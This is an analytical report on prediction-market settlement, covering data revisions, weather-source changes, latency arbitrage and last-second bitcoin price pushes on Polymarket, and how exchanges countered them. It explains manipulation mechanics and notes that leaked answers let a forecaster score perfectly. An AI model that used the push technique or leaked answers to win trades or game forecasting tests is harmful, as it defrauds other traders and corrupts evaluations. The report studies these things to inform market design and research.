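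Earthquake magnitudes are harder to handle because the US Geological Survey (USGS) routinely revises them, sometimes within hours. Polymarket Guide describes a dispute over a market called "Megaquake before August?". Someone proposed an outcome soon after the USGS listed a large enough earthquake. The proposal matched the published magnitude, but others had grounds to object because the USGS could still revise it.

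The rules for a similar market, on earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or above, dealt with this by keeping the market open for 24 hours after a qualifying earthquake appeared on the USGS list, then using the latest magnitude. Without such a clause, the ruling may depend on how quickly somebody proposes an answer. According to the same archive, UMA's voters may accept a proposal that the data supported when it was made, even if contradictory data come out later. If nobody proposes an answer before the revision, the voters must also consider the new figure.

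Suppose the USGS first lists an earthquake at 7.0 and lowers it to 6.9 three hours later. If someone proposes Yes in the first few minutes and nobody objects during the two-hour dispute period, the ruling is Yes. If the first proposal comes after four hours, the ruling is probably No. To predict the ruling, a forecaster would need to estimate how likely an earthquake is, how likely a downward revision is, and how quickly people will post bonds.

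Economic statistics can change much more. On July 3, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It cut the estimate to 14,000 on August 1 and to a loss of 13,000 on September 5. A contract on whether employment grew in June would have resolved to Yes under either of the first two figures and to No under the third. Someone who correctly sensed that hiring had stalled and bet on No would have lost money if the contract used the July release.

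The bureau revises these estimates partly because some employers answer its survey late. An agent predicting the first release is therefore predicting what the on-time employers will report, which differs slightly from how many jobs the economy added. Polymarket Guide notes a general preference for final data when a market's rules don't specify a version. That works for a car race, where officials confirm the result after a review, but the bureau can revise job figures several times, so the final figure could take many months.

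### What it is worth to know the process

A forecaster gains more from knowing about rounding at some times of day than at others. Crosier measured forecasts by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Across 7,590 daily highs in seven US cities, the Kalshi market's error was 2.4°F after its first hour of trading, on the day before the temperature was measured, and 1.9°F the next morning. At both times, the best public forecast, the Weather Service's National Blend of Models, was about 10% less accurate than the market.

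Knowing how the viewer rounds Celsius readings becomes useful late in the afternoon, after the temperature has peaked, for working out which whole degree will appear in the climate report. It doesn't help predict tomorrow's temperature, because there are no readings to decode yet.

Suppose the viewer showed a peak of 88 and a contract pays if the official high is greater than 87. A trader who takes the display literally might put the chance of a Yes at 95%. Another trader has checked past days with the same display and found that the official high was also 88 on 60% of them (an invented figure). If 60% is right, the first trader's expected Brier score is 0.36 and the second's is 0.24. Neither has forecast the weather, but the second trader could earn an average of 35 cents per contract, before fees, by selling Yes at 95 cents.

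An agent could improve on the 60% by combining sources. If an hourly report catches the peak, it will show 30.6°C for a high of 87°F or 31.1°C for a high of 88°F. How long the display stays at 88 also helps, because the official high can be 87 only if every reading in that period was 87.

Kalshi has encouraged traders to learn these details. Kalshi's *trading the weather* offers a strategy for making money "without needing to know much about predicting the weather at all". Most of its advice is to compare forecasts, but it also tells traders to find out where the day's high first appears and how daylight saving time applies. It also says that when the price of a temperature range falls to 1 cent, another trader has very likely worked out that the range can't win. With this much public advice, competition may already have removed most of the easy profit.

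Language models can do some of this research too. The planned trading bot's status page, *Research Complete* (2026), credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the research and analysis, and two people, Christian Froehlich and Wes Hines, with the strategy. The bot was to run on simple if-then rules, without a language model. As of February 2026, its creators hadn't tested the strategy against historical prices. The project is evidence that people use a model to study how a source works, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was profitable, or that a model would look for it without being asked.

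Some of the market's lead over public forecasts may also come from knowledge of the stations. Crosier combined the public forecasts using weights and a constant correction, both fitted to each city's past official highs. The correction would account for a station that always runs cool, for example. The market's lead over this combination was only 3 to 4%. But the combination also pools weather information from several forecasts, so the result doesn't show how much of the original lead came from knowledge of the stations.

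### When the source changes

In August 2026, Kalshi stopped using the Weather Service as its source for New York's daily high. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that notes on the contracts listed The Weather Company, a private forecasting business, as the new source from August 14. The two companies announced their partnership on August 27.

The Weather Company's announcement doesn't list the contracts that changed, but other sources fill in most of the picture:

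- **Daily highs:** Crosier ended his seven-city sample on August 12 because Kalshi changed the source after that date. Apify's *Kalshi Weather Markets API*, the guide to a commercial data tool, describes the new source as applying to daily temperature contracts in 24 cities.
- **Daily lows:** Apify's guide includes these in the change, though it is the only evidence for them here.
- **Hourly temperatures:** Kalshi's help page names The Weather Company. But Kalshi's *Get Weather Index*, a page of technical documentation, describes a city index that Kalshi computes itself as the series behind hourly markets. The two descriptions may apply to different cities or dates.
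- **Rain:** Kalshi moved Houston's daily rain contract from one airport to another on August 14, according to Apify. That establishes a change of station, but not who now supplies the figure.

The help page conflicts with this account because it still names the Weather Service as the source for daily highs and lows. The page is undated, and it tells traders to check each contract's own rules. The notes Gil saw on the contracts are better evidence, so the help page is probably out of date on this point.

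The thermometers seem to have stayed the same after the change. Apify still lists Central Park for New York and Midway Airport for Chicago. Its sample Chicago contract for September 21 closed at 1:00 AM local time, which suggests the measurement day still follows standard time.

Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) explains that The Weather Company now compares readings with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values, before Kalshi uses them. Its system takes in government observations and readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. This should make it harder to win by heating one thermometer, a concern since someone allegedly tampered with a Paris airport sensor earlier that year. But a trader who knows exactly how the Weather Service arrives at a temperature may no longer know how the temperature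 that settles the bet is calculated.

The announcement does not include the typical difference between the old figures and the new ones. Readers of Brown's articles describe a similar switch at ForecastEx, from the Weather Service to the website Weather Underground. One anonymous reader claims that Weather Underground misses the official high half the time and is usually one degree low. The reader offers no data, but the claim fits Brown's example, in which the hourly reports gave 86 and the climate report gave 87.

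A steady difference of one degree would be expensive for a forecaster who didn't notice it. Suppose an agent expects a high of 88°F, with normally distributed errors of about 1.9°F, the size of the market's error on the morning of the day. It would give a contract for "greater than 87" a 60% chance. If the new source runs one degree lower, the true chance is 40%, and the agent's expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.28. Its temperature error would also rise, from 1.88°F to

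√(1.88² + 1²) = 2.13°F.

The National Blend of Models had an error of 2.12°F at that hour. So an unnoticed shift of one degree would eliminate the market's advantage over the best public forecast, even if the traders understood the weather just as well.

How long the loss lasts depends on what the agent checks. If it checks only its own forecast errors in one city, it needs about 15 days to distinguish a one-degree shift from ordinary errors, assuming errors on different days are independent. If it compares the old and new sources' same-day figures, it could spot a steady difference within a few days. Crosier avoided the problem by leaving out every contract that used the new source.

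Some sources change their processing every week. Kalshi's own temperature index combines readings from several stations in a city, rejects those that fail its quality checks, and sometimes fills a gap with an earlier airport report. Each station has a fixed weight and an offset for how much warmer or cooler it normally runs than the others. According to Kalshi's *Get Weather Index Calibrations*, the exchange re-estimates the offsets weekly and publishes every version so anyone can reproduce past values. An agent trained on last month's offsets would be slightly wrong, but it could look up the current ones.

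Kalshi now lets users request contracts on the weather in areas as small as a square kilometre, according to CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026). Few areas that small contain an official weather station, so the figure that settles a contract will presumably have to be calculated from readings taken elsewhere. An agent that could reproduce the calculation would be very good at predicting how the contract settles, even if nobody had measured the temperature in that area.

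## How much can an agent gain by being first to the answer?

A trader who knows how a source calculates its figure can sometimes work out the answer before it is public. Until the price adjusts, that trader can buy the winning side from people who don't know the answer yet. The profit depends on how far the price still has to move, how many contracts are for sale at the old price, and how many other traders have also worked out the answer.

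### Six moments in the life of a question

Every timing advantage comes from a delay between two of six moments: the event, the first observation of it, the official publication, the change in the market price, the close of trading, and the ruling. The order can vary. Prices often move before the official publication because traders watch faster feeds, and some contracts stop trading before the source publishes.

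| Delay | How a trader uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event to first observation | Observe the event directly | A spectator sees a goal before the broadcast reaches viewers |
| First observation to official publication | Follow a faster feed than the named source | Live readings show the day's peak temperature hours before the climate report |
| Official publication to price change | Read the source before other traders do | Strategy's filing on its bitcoin sale took Yes from about 10 cents to about 80 |
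| Price change to close of trading | Buy the side that has almost certainly won | A contract still costs 98 cents after the result is known |
| Close of trading to ruling | Wait for the money | A disputed Polymarket question can take six days |

A trader who buys at 98 cents gains 2 cents if the ruling is the expected one and loses 98 if it isn't, so one surprise ruling cancels the profit from 49 successful trades. The trader's money is also tied up until settlement, and *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats that wait as a reason for near-certain contracts to trade below $1. Fees hardly matter at these prices. Under the 4% rate that the paper uses for politics markets, the fee on a 99-cent contract is about 0.04 cents.

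### What it is worth to see the answer first

Suppose a contract costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the answer is Yes. A few seconds before the price moves, another feed shows that the answer is Yes. A trader who buys 100 contracts in that time pays $60 and later receives $100, making $40 without forecasting anything.

A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of Yes at 65% when the market price implies 60% earns an eighth as much, an average of 5 cents per contract before fees.

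Waiting also helps when a grader scores probabilities, because a forecaster who can already see the answer can get a perfect Brier score. Whether answers leak into the training questions therefore matters a great deal.

Real trades fall short of the 40 cents for several reasons. Fees are the easiest to calculate. Polymarket charges the trader who accepts an existing offer (the taker) a fee of

number of contracts × rate × p × (1 − p),

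where p is the price. The rate on its five- and 15-minute bitcoin contracts has been 0.05 since November 20, 2026. For 100 contracts at $0.60, the fee is 100 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.40 = $1.20, so the profit falls to $38.80. The forecaster with the 5-cent advantage pays the same fee and loses about a quarter of the expected profit.

A thin market can cost the fast trader far more than the fee. If only 100 contracts are for sale at 60 cents, with another 100 each at 70, 80 and 90, buying all 400 costs $300 plus $3.50 in fees, which leaves a profit of $96.50. A trader who assumed all 400 were available at 60 cents would have expected $155.20. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated prediction-market strategies, warns about this problem. It also finds that fees turn some profitable runs into losing ones. For one version of its strategy, a 1% fee made the median return negative, although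 the mean stayed positive.

The faster feed may also differ from the ruling. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied five-minute bitcoin contracts that pay according to a Chainlink price drawn from several exchanges. The price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, finished on the same side as the ruling about 85% of the time. At that rate, a trader who saw Binance's final price early and bought at 60 cents would make an average of 25 cents per contract before the fee. The 85% is itself an average, and the signal is presumably less reliable when the price finishes close to the line.

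Finally, other traders see the same feed. If ten equally fast programs compete for the 100 contracts at 60 cents, each can expect about $3.88 per opportunity, minus whatever it spends on speed. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that the top 1% of addresses that post offers accounted for 84.1% of the volume on that side. Many of the offers at an old price therefore belong to large, experienced traders who are also watching the feed and will try to withdraw them.

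### Did bitcoin contracts lag the exchanges?

Polymarket's short bitcoin contracts are a natural place to look for these profits because exchanges publish bitcoin's price many times a second. *OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) recorded Binance trades and Polymarket's 15-minute contracts between February and May 2026. It measured the delay between the two markets using 15,148 occasions when bitcoin moved at least 0.05% within a second. In 4,272 of them, Polymarket's best offer to buy "Up" moved in the same direction within two seconds. The median delay was 347 milliseconds.

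Young timed both feeds on the same computer, so the result doesn't depend on whether the two exchanges' clocks agree. The result is the head start a trader at that location would have had. But the median covers only the 28% of moves that had a matching response. After the other moves, the contract may not have needed a new price, for example because one side had already almost won.

Young didn't make any money from the 347-millisecond delay. The project began as an attempt to trade on the relationship between the two exchanges, using a statistical model with 43 inputs. On data it hadn't trained on, the model had a Brier score of 0.165, slightly worse than the 0.163 for Polymarket's own prices. In simulated trading with 1% fees and 0.5% lost to worse prices, it lost about 11.6% of the stake per attempted trade.

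This is good evidence against the idea that anyone with a Binance feed could make easy profits in early 2026. It doesn't rule out profits for faster traders, since Young tested a fairly simple forecasting model and didn't trade live.

The best-known success story is much weaker evidence. In *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, Chepkova (2026) describes a wallet that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading 15-minute crypto contracts whose prices lagged the exchanges. The article doesn't include the trade-by-trade record needed to show that the profit came from speed.

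A single wallet's spectacular gain could be luck. With fair bets and no fees, the chance of turning $300 into $400,000 can't exceed 300/400,000, or 1 in 1,333. Telonex, a data vendor, counted 46,945 wallets in these markets in one week of February 2026. If each had gambled $300 this way, we would expect at most about 35 to succeed. Most people don't gamble like that, and thousands of small, steady wins would be hard to attribute to luck, but showing this would require a published record of those wins.

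Blockchain records show that programs do much of the trading. In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, Armani (2026) classified the addresses that accepted offers by how often and at what hours they traded. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, automated addresses accounted for 55% of volume in five-minute markets and 62% in 15-minute markets, compared with 31% in contracts lasting four hours or more. Their trades in the five- and 15-minute markets averaged only $6 to $7. At 60 cents each, $6.50 buys about 11 contracts, so even the maximum gain of 40 cents per contract yields only a little over $4. A program needs many such trades to make a large profit. The volume figures don't show how many of these programs were profitable or how many relied on speed.

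None of this is evidence about language models. An agent that runs on a language model would usually need more than a third of a second to write a sentence, so it would have to hand the trading to a simpler program. It has a better chance when the news takes some reading to understand, as with Strategy's filing, or when prices respond slowly. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) reports that Kalshi's basketball prices can adjust gradually to public events during a game.

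### Arbitrage is a different trade

The $40 million in yearly profits often quoted in articles about fast trading programs comes from a study of arbitrage, which means buying a set of contracts that together must pay more than they cost. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and receive $1 whatever the ruling is. The trader can make this profit without being first to the answer, or knowing it at all.

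Markets with several possible outcomes offer another version. Suppose Yes costs 40, 35 and 30 cents for three candidates, and No costs 60, 65 and 70 cents. Only one candidate can win, so two of the three No contracts will pay. Buying all three costs $1.95 and returns $2.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for such trades in Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They collected 86 million orders from blockchain records and dropped those under $2. They grouped each wallet's trades within windows of about an hour and counted how many complete sets of contracts the wallet had bought. They estimated profit as the guaranteed payment on those sets minus their cost. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time.

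| Trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying Yes and No on one outcome for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling Yes and No on one outcome for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying Yes on all the outcomes of a market | $11.1 million |
| Buying No on all the outcomes of a market | $17.3 million |
| Selling across the outcomes of a market | $0.6 million |
| Combining two related markets | $0.1 million |

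Arbitrage profits totaled about $39.6 million, and the ten most profitable accounts made roughly a fifth of that. Some of the trades involved risk, because the method counts buying Yes at noon and No at 12:50 as one arbitrage even though the trader is exposed to price changes in between. It also counts trades that leave out unlikely outcomes, using an estimated price for the missing contracts.

Chepkova attributes the $40 million to "execution speed rather than predictive accuracy". Predictive accuracy can be ruled out, since arbitrage requires no prediction. But the study behind the figure treats trades up to an hour apart as simultaneous, so it can't measure the value of a few hundred milliseconds. The study also ended in April 2025, and Armani dates Polymarket's first 15-minute crypto contracts to September of that year, so the $40 million can't include profits from them.

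Speed probably still helps with arbitrage, because whoever acts first gets the cheap contracts, but the size of the advantage is hard to measure. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it could miss opportunities that appeared and disappeared between checks.

Saguillo and colleagues gave a DeepSeek language model 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election and asked it which combinations of outcomes were possible. The model did not trade. After an automatic check, 374 pairs looked suitable for arbitrage, but the researchers read them and found that only 13 actually were. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs.

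### A two-second head start in 2013

People paid for early answers long before AI agents could trade. The data company Thomson Reuters bought the right to distribute the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, a monthly survey that moves the stock market. The index became public at 10:00 AM, but Thomson Reuters gave it to subscribers at 9:55. Clients who paid extra for a high-speed feed got it two seconds earlier, at 9:54:58.

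In *Early Peek Advantage?* (2017), the economists Hu, Pan and Wang found a burst of trading at the start of the two-second window. Prices fully adjusted in less than 200 milliseconds, so ordinary subscribers who traded at 9:55 were too late. In July 2013, during an investigation by New York's attorney general, Thomson Reuters suspended the paid two-second head start, but subscribers still had the figure five minutes before the public.

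### What exchanges have tried

Prediction markets usually can't control when the world finds out about an event, so they try to make speed less valuable. Polymarket's main tool is a short delay on orders that would accept an existing offer. Polymarket holds such an order, checks it again, and then matches it with any offers that remain. The delay gives sellers time to withdraw offers whose prices are out of date.

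The delay works badly if the buyer can cancel. A program could place an order, watch Binance for a quarter of a second, and cancel if the price moved the wrong way. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that Polymarket closed this loophole on June 5, 2026 by blocking cancellations during the delay.

Polymarket has changed the length of the delay several times:

- **Early 2026:** An article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC quotes traders who noticed that a 500-millisecond delay had disappeared without an announcement.
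- **June:** The delay on crypto and finance markets was 250 milliseconds.
- **August 17:** Polymarket cut it to 50 milliseconds on crypto markets.
- **September 4:** Polymarket raised it to 150 milliseconds.

If the 347-millisecond lag still held, a fast trader would have a head start of 97 milliseconds under a 250-millisecond delay and 297 milliseconds under a 50-millisecond delay. These figures are rough because sellers may react faster now than in the spring. In its announcements, Polymarket didn't explain the changes or report their effect, but tripling the delay after 18 days suggests that 50 milliseconds was too short.

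Delays can also favour professionals. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) describes a three-second delay on sports bets at Crypto.com that doesn't apply to market makers, the firms that continuously post prices. They can change their prices while a customer's order is waiting. This protects them from spectators who bet by phone while watching the event in person, but it also gives them three seconds to react to news that the customer has already acted on.

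Fees take a share of the profit instead. In January 2026, Polymarket introduced a fee on 15-minute crypto markets. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes it as a response to traders exploiting slow prices. The fee was highest for contracts priced at 50 cents, at 1.56% of the trade's value. The current fee on short bitcoin contracts is 2.5% at that price, down from 3.5% before November 20.

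A fee of this size removes small advantages but not large ones. At a price of 60 cents, the current fee is 1.2 cents per contract, so a trader can expect a profit only if the contract's true chance of paying out is above 61.2%. The fee barely reduces the profit of someone who has already seen the answer. Armani's figures show that programs still dominated the 15-minute markets a month after the fee began. The figures don't include the same measurement from before January, so they can't show whether the fee drove out any of the traders it targeted.

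Closing trading before a result is published can stop people from profiting by reading it first. Kalshi's contract on New York's daily high stops trading at 11:59 PM, before the next morning's report. But live readings have usually shown the peak by late afternoon, so traders can still gain by seeing those first. To prevent that too, Kalshi would have to stop trading before the hottest part of the day, and people could no longer trade on new information about the afternoon's weather.

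In August 2026, Polymarket also began settling its short crypto contracts on an average price instead of a single reading. Dai and colleagues found that this largely ended attempts to push the price at settlement. That is a separate problem from learning the answer early, which averaging may even make easier. Suppose a contract uses the average of the last 60 seconds, and for the first 50 of them bitcoin has averaged $30 above the level it needs to beat. To change the result, the price would have to average more than $150 below that level for the remaining ten seconds. A trader whose program keeps a running average could be almost sure of the result while someone watching only the latest price still thinks it is close.

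## What happens when a bettor can change the official figure?

Dai and colleagues posted evidence that some traders were deciding the outcomes of Polymarket's short-term bitcoin contracts, five weeks before Polymarket began settling those contracts on an average price. The traders seem to have bought contracts on one side, then bought or sold enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to move the official price across the threshold, so they didn't have to predict the price or learn it before anyone else.

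### Why a small bet can move a big market

In each five-minute contract, Up wins if bitcoin closes no lower than it opened. Until August 2026, the opening and closing prices were single readings from Chainlink's feed, which combines prices from many exchanges. A trader can move the combined price with a large enough order on Binance alone. This works because other traders profit from any price gap between exchanges, and their trading keeps Binance's price within a few hundredths of a percent of the combined price.

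A bettor may need to move the price only slightly to change the result. Bitcoin's median move over five minutes is 0.066%, or $66 at a price of $100,000, and a quarter of moves are less than $29.

Take a trader who holds N Up contracts when bitcoin is just below the line and there are seconds to go. A push pays if

N × (increase in the chance that Up wins) > cost of the push.

The cost is much less than the value of the bitcoin, because the trader can sell it again afterwards. What the trader loses is the fees, plus the difference between buying at a price they have just pushed up and selling after it slips back. Suppose the trader holds 9,000 contracts and a push raises the chance of winning from 40% to 65%. That is worth 9,000 × 0.25 = $2,250. If the push takes $1 million of bitcoin and the round trip costs 0.1%, the trader pays $1,000 and comes out $1,250 ahead. (All these figures are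 invented.)

In the median five-minute cycle, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. The bitcoin market is thirty times larger, but a manipulator needs to outweigh the other traders for only a few seconds of the cycle.

Dai and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the two markets, in which the manipulator pushes only when the price has moved against her and is still close to the line. If the price is already where she needs it, a push costs money and gains nothing. She also deliberately skips some cycles, because market makers on the bitcoin exchange can see the contract trades. If she pushed every time, they would learn to treat late purchases as probable pushes and barely move their prices in response.

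Market makers' suspicion hurts ordinary contract holders, even those who never trade with a manipulator. Suppose bitcoin dips early in the cycle and an ordinary buyer arrives late. If there were no manipulators, that purchase would bring the price back to the line and give Up an even chance. But when manipulators may be trading, market makers discount the purchase because it might be a push, so the price stops slightly short of the line. In the model's worked example, someone who pays 50 cents for Up wins only 47% of the time.

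### The last ten seconds

Polymarket launched the five-minute contract on February 12, 2026, so Dai and colleagues could compare Binance trading before and after that date. They divided each five-minute cycle into 30 ten-second slices and measured the net order flow in each, which is the dollar value of purchases minus sales by traders who accepted existing offers. They then compared the last slice with the first 25, both from July 1 to October 8, 2025, before any of these contracts existed, and from February 12 to April 8, 2026. A general rise in bitcoin trading would affect all the slices together, so comparing slices within the same cycle helps control for it.

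In 2025, trading in the last ten seconds of the cycle was similar to trading in any other ten seconds. After the launch, net order flow in those last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the cycle, was about 50% higher than before. Price moves in those seconds were 15% larger.

People trade at round times for many reasons, so the timing alone isn't conclusive. The price after the close is better evidence. If the late buyers had known something about bitcoin's value, the price should have stayed where they left it. Instead, about a tenth of the price move in the last slice reversed within the next ten seconds, which didn't happen before the launch.

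The most persuasive comparison is between cycles within the later period. In about 6% of them, Up still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds to go, so a small push could decide the result. In these cycles, the last-slice jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and a quarter of the last price move reversed, compared with a tenth in the others. It is not obvious why a new kind of trading program on Binance would be most active when a Polymarket contract was near 50 cents, though it might well have been active at five-minute marks.

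Market makers on Polymarket seem to have recognized the danger. As these near-even cycles approached their close, the quantity on offer near the current price fell about 64% further than in other cycles. On Binance, where pushing the price without new information doesn't harm market makers, that quantity rose by 19%.

### Which cycles and which wallets?

Dai and colleagues looked for the cycles most likely to contain a push by dividing the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the median net order flow of the first 25 slices. They labelled the top tenth "manipulated". These 1,613 cycles, out of 16,073, had ratios of at least 16.11, and their flow in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the rest. The ratio doesn't use the contract's price or its result, so the researchers could then examine the results without circular reasoning.

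"High-push" would be a more neutral label. The cut-off always selects a tenth of the cycles, whatever happened in them, so it can't show how common manipulation was. The ratio also tends to be larger in quiet periods, because its denominator is smaller. That probably explains part of why 44% of the high-push cycles fell on weekends, compared with 27% of the others.

When a side cost at least 90 cents with ten seconds left and a push went against it, that side lost in about 104 of 304 cycles, or 34% of the time. In normal cycles, such favourites lost 1% of the time. A trader who paid 95 cents for the favourite, expecting to make 5 cents, would have lost an average of 29 cents per contract when a push went against it.

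Some of that gap would appear whatever the traders' motives, because the comparison sorts cycles by the direction of the late trading, and a huge sale of bitcoin in the last ten seconds makes Down more likely to win. The 34% is good evidence that late orders decided outcomes. The near-even cycles and the reversals matter more for judging motive.

Every Polymarket trade is public, so Dai and colleagues could also see who gained. They classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five high-push cycles and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both conditions. These wallets gained $8.2 million in the high-push cycles and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the high-push cycles, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

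The study selected these wallets for their profits. Nobody observed their owners placing the orders on Binance, and the study acknowledges that a trader could pass the filter through luck or unrelated information. A fast trader who saw the push on Binance and bought the winning side in time could also have qualified. The selection rule guarantees a good part of the combined profit, since 821 wallets with at least $2,000 each must have made at least $1.6 million between them. Breaking even elsewhere doesn't rule out luck, because a group of lucky gamblers would also break even once their luck ran out.

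The flagged wallets tended to build their positions steadily through the cycle. By the close of cycles with an upward push, they held about 8,800 more Up contracts than Down contracts as a group. This pattern doesn't fit traders who waited to see the push, but it would fit lucky ones. The flagged wallets' total gains also depend on where the filter is set, ranging from $4.1 million to $10 million across twenty versions.

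All these gains exclude Polymarket's fees and whatever the pushes cost on Binance. The flagged wallets made $5,096 per high-push cycle, against an average push of $1.7 million, so they came out ahead as a group only if the pushes cost less than about 0.3% of their size. If buying and reselling the bitcoin cost 0.1% each way, about a third of the gain would remain.

### Could the late orders be hedges?

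The late trading could have an innocent explanation. A market maker that has sold a lot of Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying bitcoin. If many market makers did this near the close, their purchases could push the price above the level at which Up contracts pay out, without anyone intending it.

Dai and colleagues have three replies, the simplest of which concerns the near-certain cycles. When Up costs 3 cents, a small move in bitcoin's price hardly changes Up's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet when late orders in these cycles went against the favourite, they overturned the outcome a third of the time.

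They also argue that the timing doesn't fit hedging. The market makers' exposure grew gradually over the five minutes, so their hedges should have grown with it. But in cycles with an upward push, cumulative net buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million of net buying arrived in the last ten seconds.

Finally, the market makers as a group were short only about 1,350 Up contracts, so they could lose at most $1,350. Dai and colleagues think it would be absurd to hedge that risk with $1.7 million of bitcoin, even if a market maker might wait until the end to hedge.

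Hedging may account for some of the late orders, but it is a poor explanation for most of them. With ten seconds left and bitcoin exactly on the line, a typical upward move of 0.02% raises the chance of an Up win from 50% to about 84%, which changes the value of 1,350 contracts by roughly $450. A trader needs more than $2 million of bitcoin to make $450 from that move, so the textbook hedge would briefly be about as large as the late orders. But at a fee of 0.1%, a $1.7 million purchase costs $1,700 in fees, which is more than the whole amount at risk. The textbook hedge is also large only when the price is near the line, as it was in fewer than one in five of the high-push cycles.

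### Two possible remedies

A longer contract should be harder to manipulate because bitcoin's price has more time to move too far for a bettor's trades to change the outcome. In Dai and colleagues' model, manipulation can work only if buy and sell orders before the close have nearly balanced. If 30% of those orders come from traders who know which way the price is going, the chance of a near balance in the model is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 7% after twenty.

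Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract provides a test. It began trading in October 2025, four months before the five-minute contract, and also settled on a single reading. The researchers compared quarter-hour marks with the other five-minute marks, before and after the fifteen-minute contract's launch. Order flow in the last ten seconds jumped by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They detected no effect on the size of price moves and found no reversal.

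The longer horizon may not be the only reason for such a large difference. If bitcoin's price moves at random, its typical distance from the starting price grows with the square root of time. After fifteen minutes it should be about 1.7 times as far away as after five, so it should finish close enough for a push to change the outcome about 42% less often. The drop from 50% to 7% is larger. Manipulators respond to profit, so a modest fall in opportunities could drive out most of them, or perhaps nobody had yet perfected the technique in late 2025. The reversal after the five-minute contract's launch was deeper when both contracts settled at the same moment, perhaps because a push is worth more when it can win two bets.

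The other remedy is the averaging that Polymarket introduced for five-minute contracts on August 7, 2026, over 30 seconds at first and over 60 from August 14. If a trader raises the price by $30 for the last ten seconds, a single closing reading rises by the full $30. The 60-second average rises by only

(50 × $0 + 10 × $30) / 60 = $5,

which is a sixth as much. To move the average by $30, the trader would have to push the price up by $180 for ten seconds, or hold it $30 higher for a full minute while other traders sell into the rise.

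Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days starting August 14. Before the switch, the last-slice jump in order flow was 3.3 times as large in near-even cycles as in the others. Afterwards, there was no detectable difference. Across all cycles, the jump relative to 2025 fell from 30% to 13%, and the remaining late orders no longer moved bitcoin's price more than usual.

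They also stopped changing results. The table compares how often the less likely side won when the late order flow favoured it with how often it won in normal cycles.

| Price of the favourite | Feb–Apr, with a push | Feb–Apr, normal | Aug–Oct, with a push | Aug–Oct, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
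| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |

The favourite's price is from ten seconds before the close in the earlier period. In the later period, it is from 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging begins. The low percentages in the first two rows after the switch probably come from only a few dozen cycles each, so they are not good evidence that pushes had begun to backfire.

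Profits fell even more sharply. Using the same filter, Dai and colleagues found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million on high-push cycles in the 79 days before the switch. In the 79 days after it, these wallets made about $8,000 on such cycles. Only 323 of them were still trading the contract, but they took part in about 1,850 cycles each, so they had plenty of chances.

Some of that fall would have happened without a rule change. A group chosen for its past winnings usually does worse in the next period, because some of its members were lucky. A better test would be to choose the wallets in the spring and see whether they kept winning in June and July, under the old rule. The change in the outcomes is more convincing evidence for averaging, since it doesn't depend on choosing any wallets.

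Publicity could also have discouraged manipulators. Bloomberg covered the study on July 15, about two weeks before Polymarket announced the new rule on July 30. But fear of exposure can't explain why the large late orders that still arrived no longer decided the results. Under the fixed cut-off, 6.2% of cycles still counted as high-push after the switch, compared with 10.3% before it. If the large orders in those later cycles were mostly ordinary bursts of trading, many of the cycles labelled manipulated in the spring may have been ordinary as well.

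Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute. The researchers looked for this and found a little more trading earlier in the minute, but the increase wasn't concentrated in the near-even cycles, and nobody seemed to make unusual profits from it.

### When manipulators make prices more accurate

Economists who study prediction markets have often worried little about manipulation. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) modelled a trader who wants the market *price* to be at a certain level, perhaps to influence officials who consult it. The other traders don't know which level. In that model, more uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate on average.

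A manipulator who trades at bad prices gives money away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the event has a 60% chance, and a manipulator buys until the contract costs 75 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 75 cents and earn an average of 15 cents per contract. This potential profit encourages people to research the question, and their trading brings the price back. *Rah Price Manipulators*, Robin Hanson's blog summary of the argument, compares manipulators to "noise traders", people whose trades have nothing to do with what an asset is worth and whose presence increases the reward for being informed.

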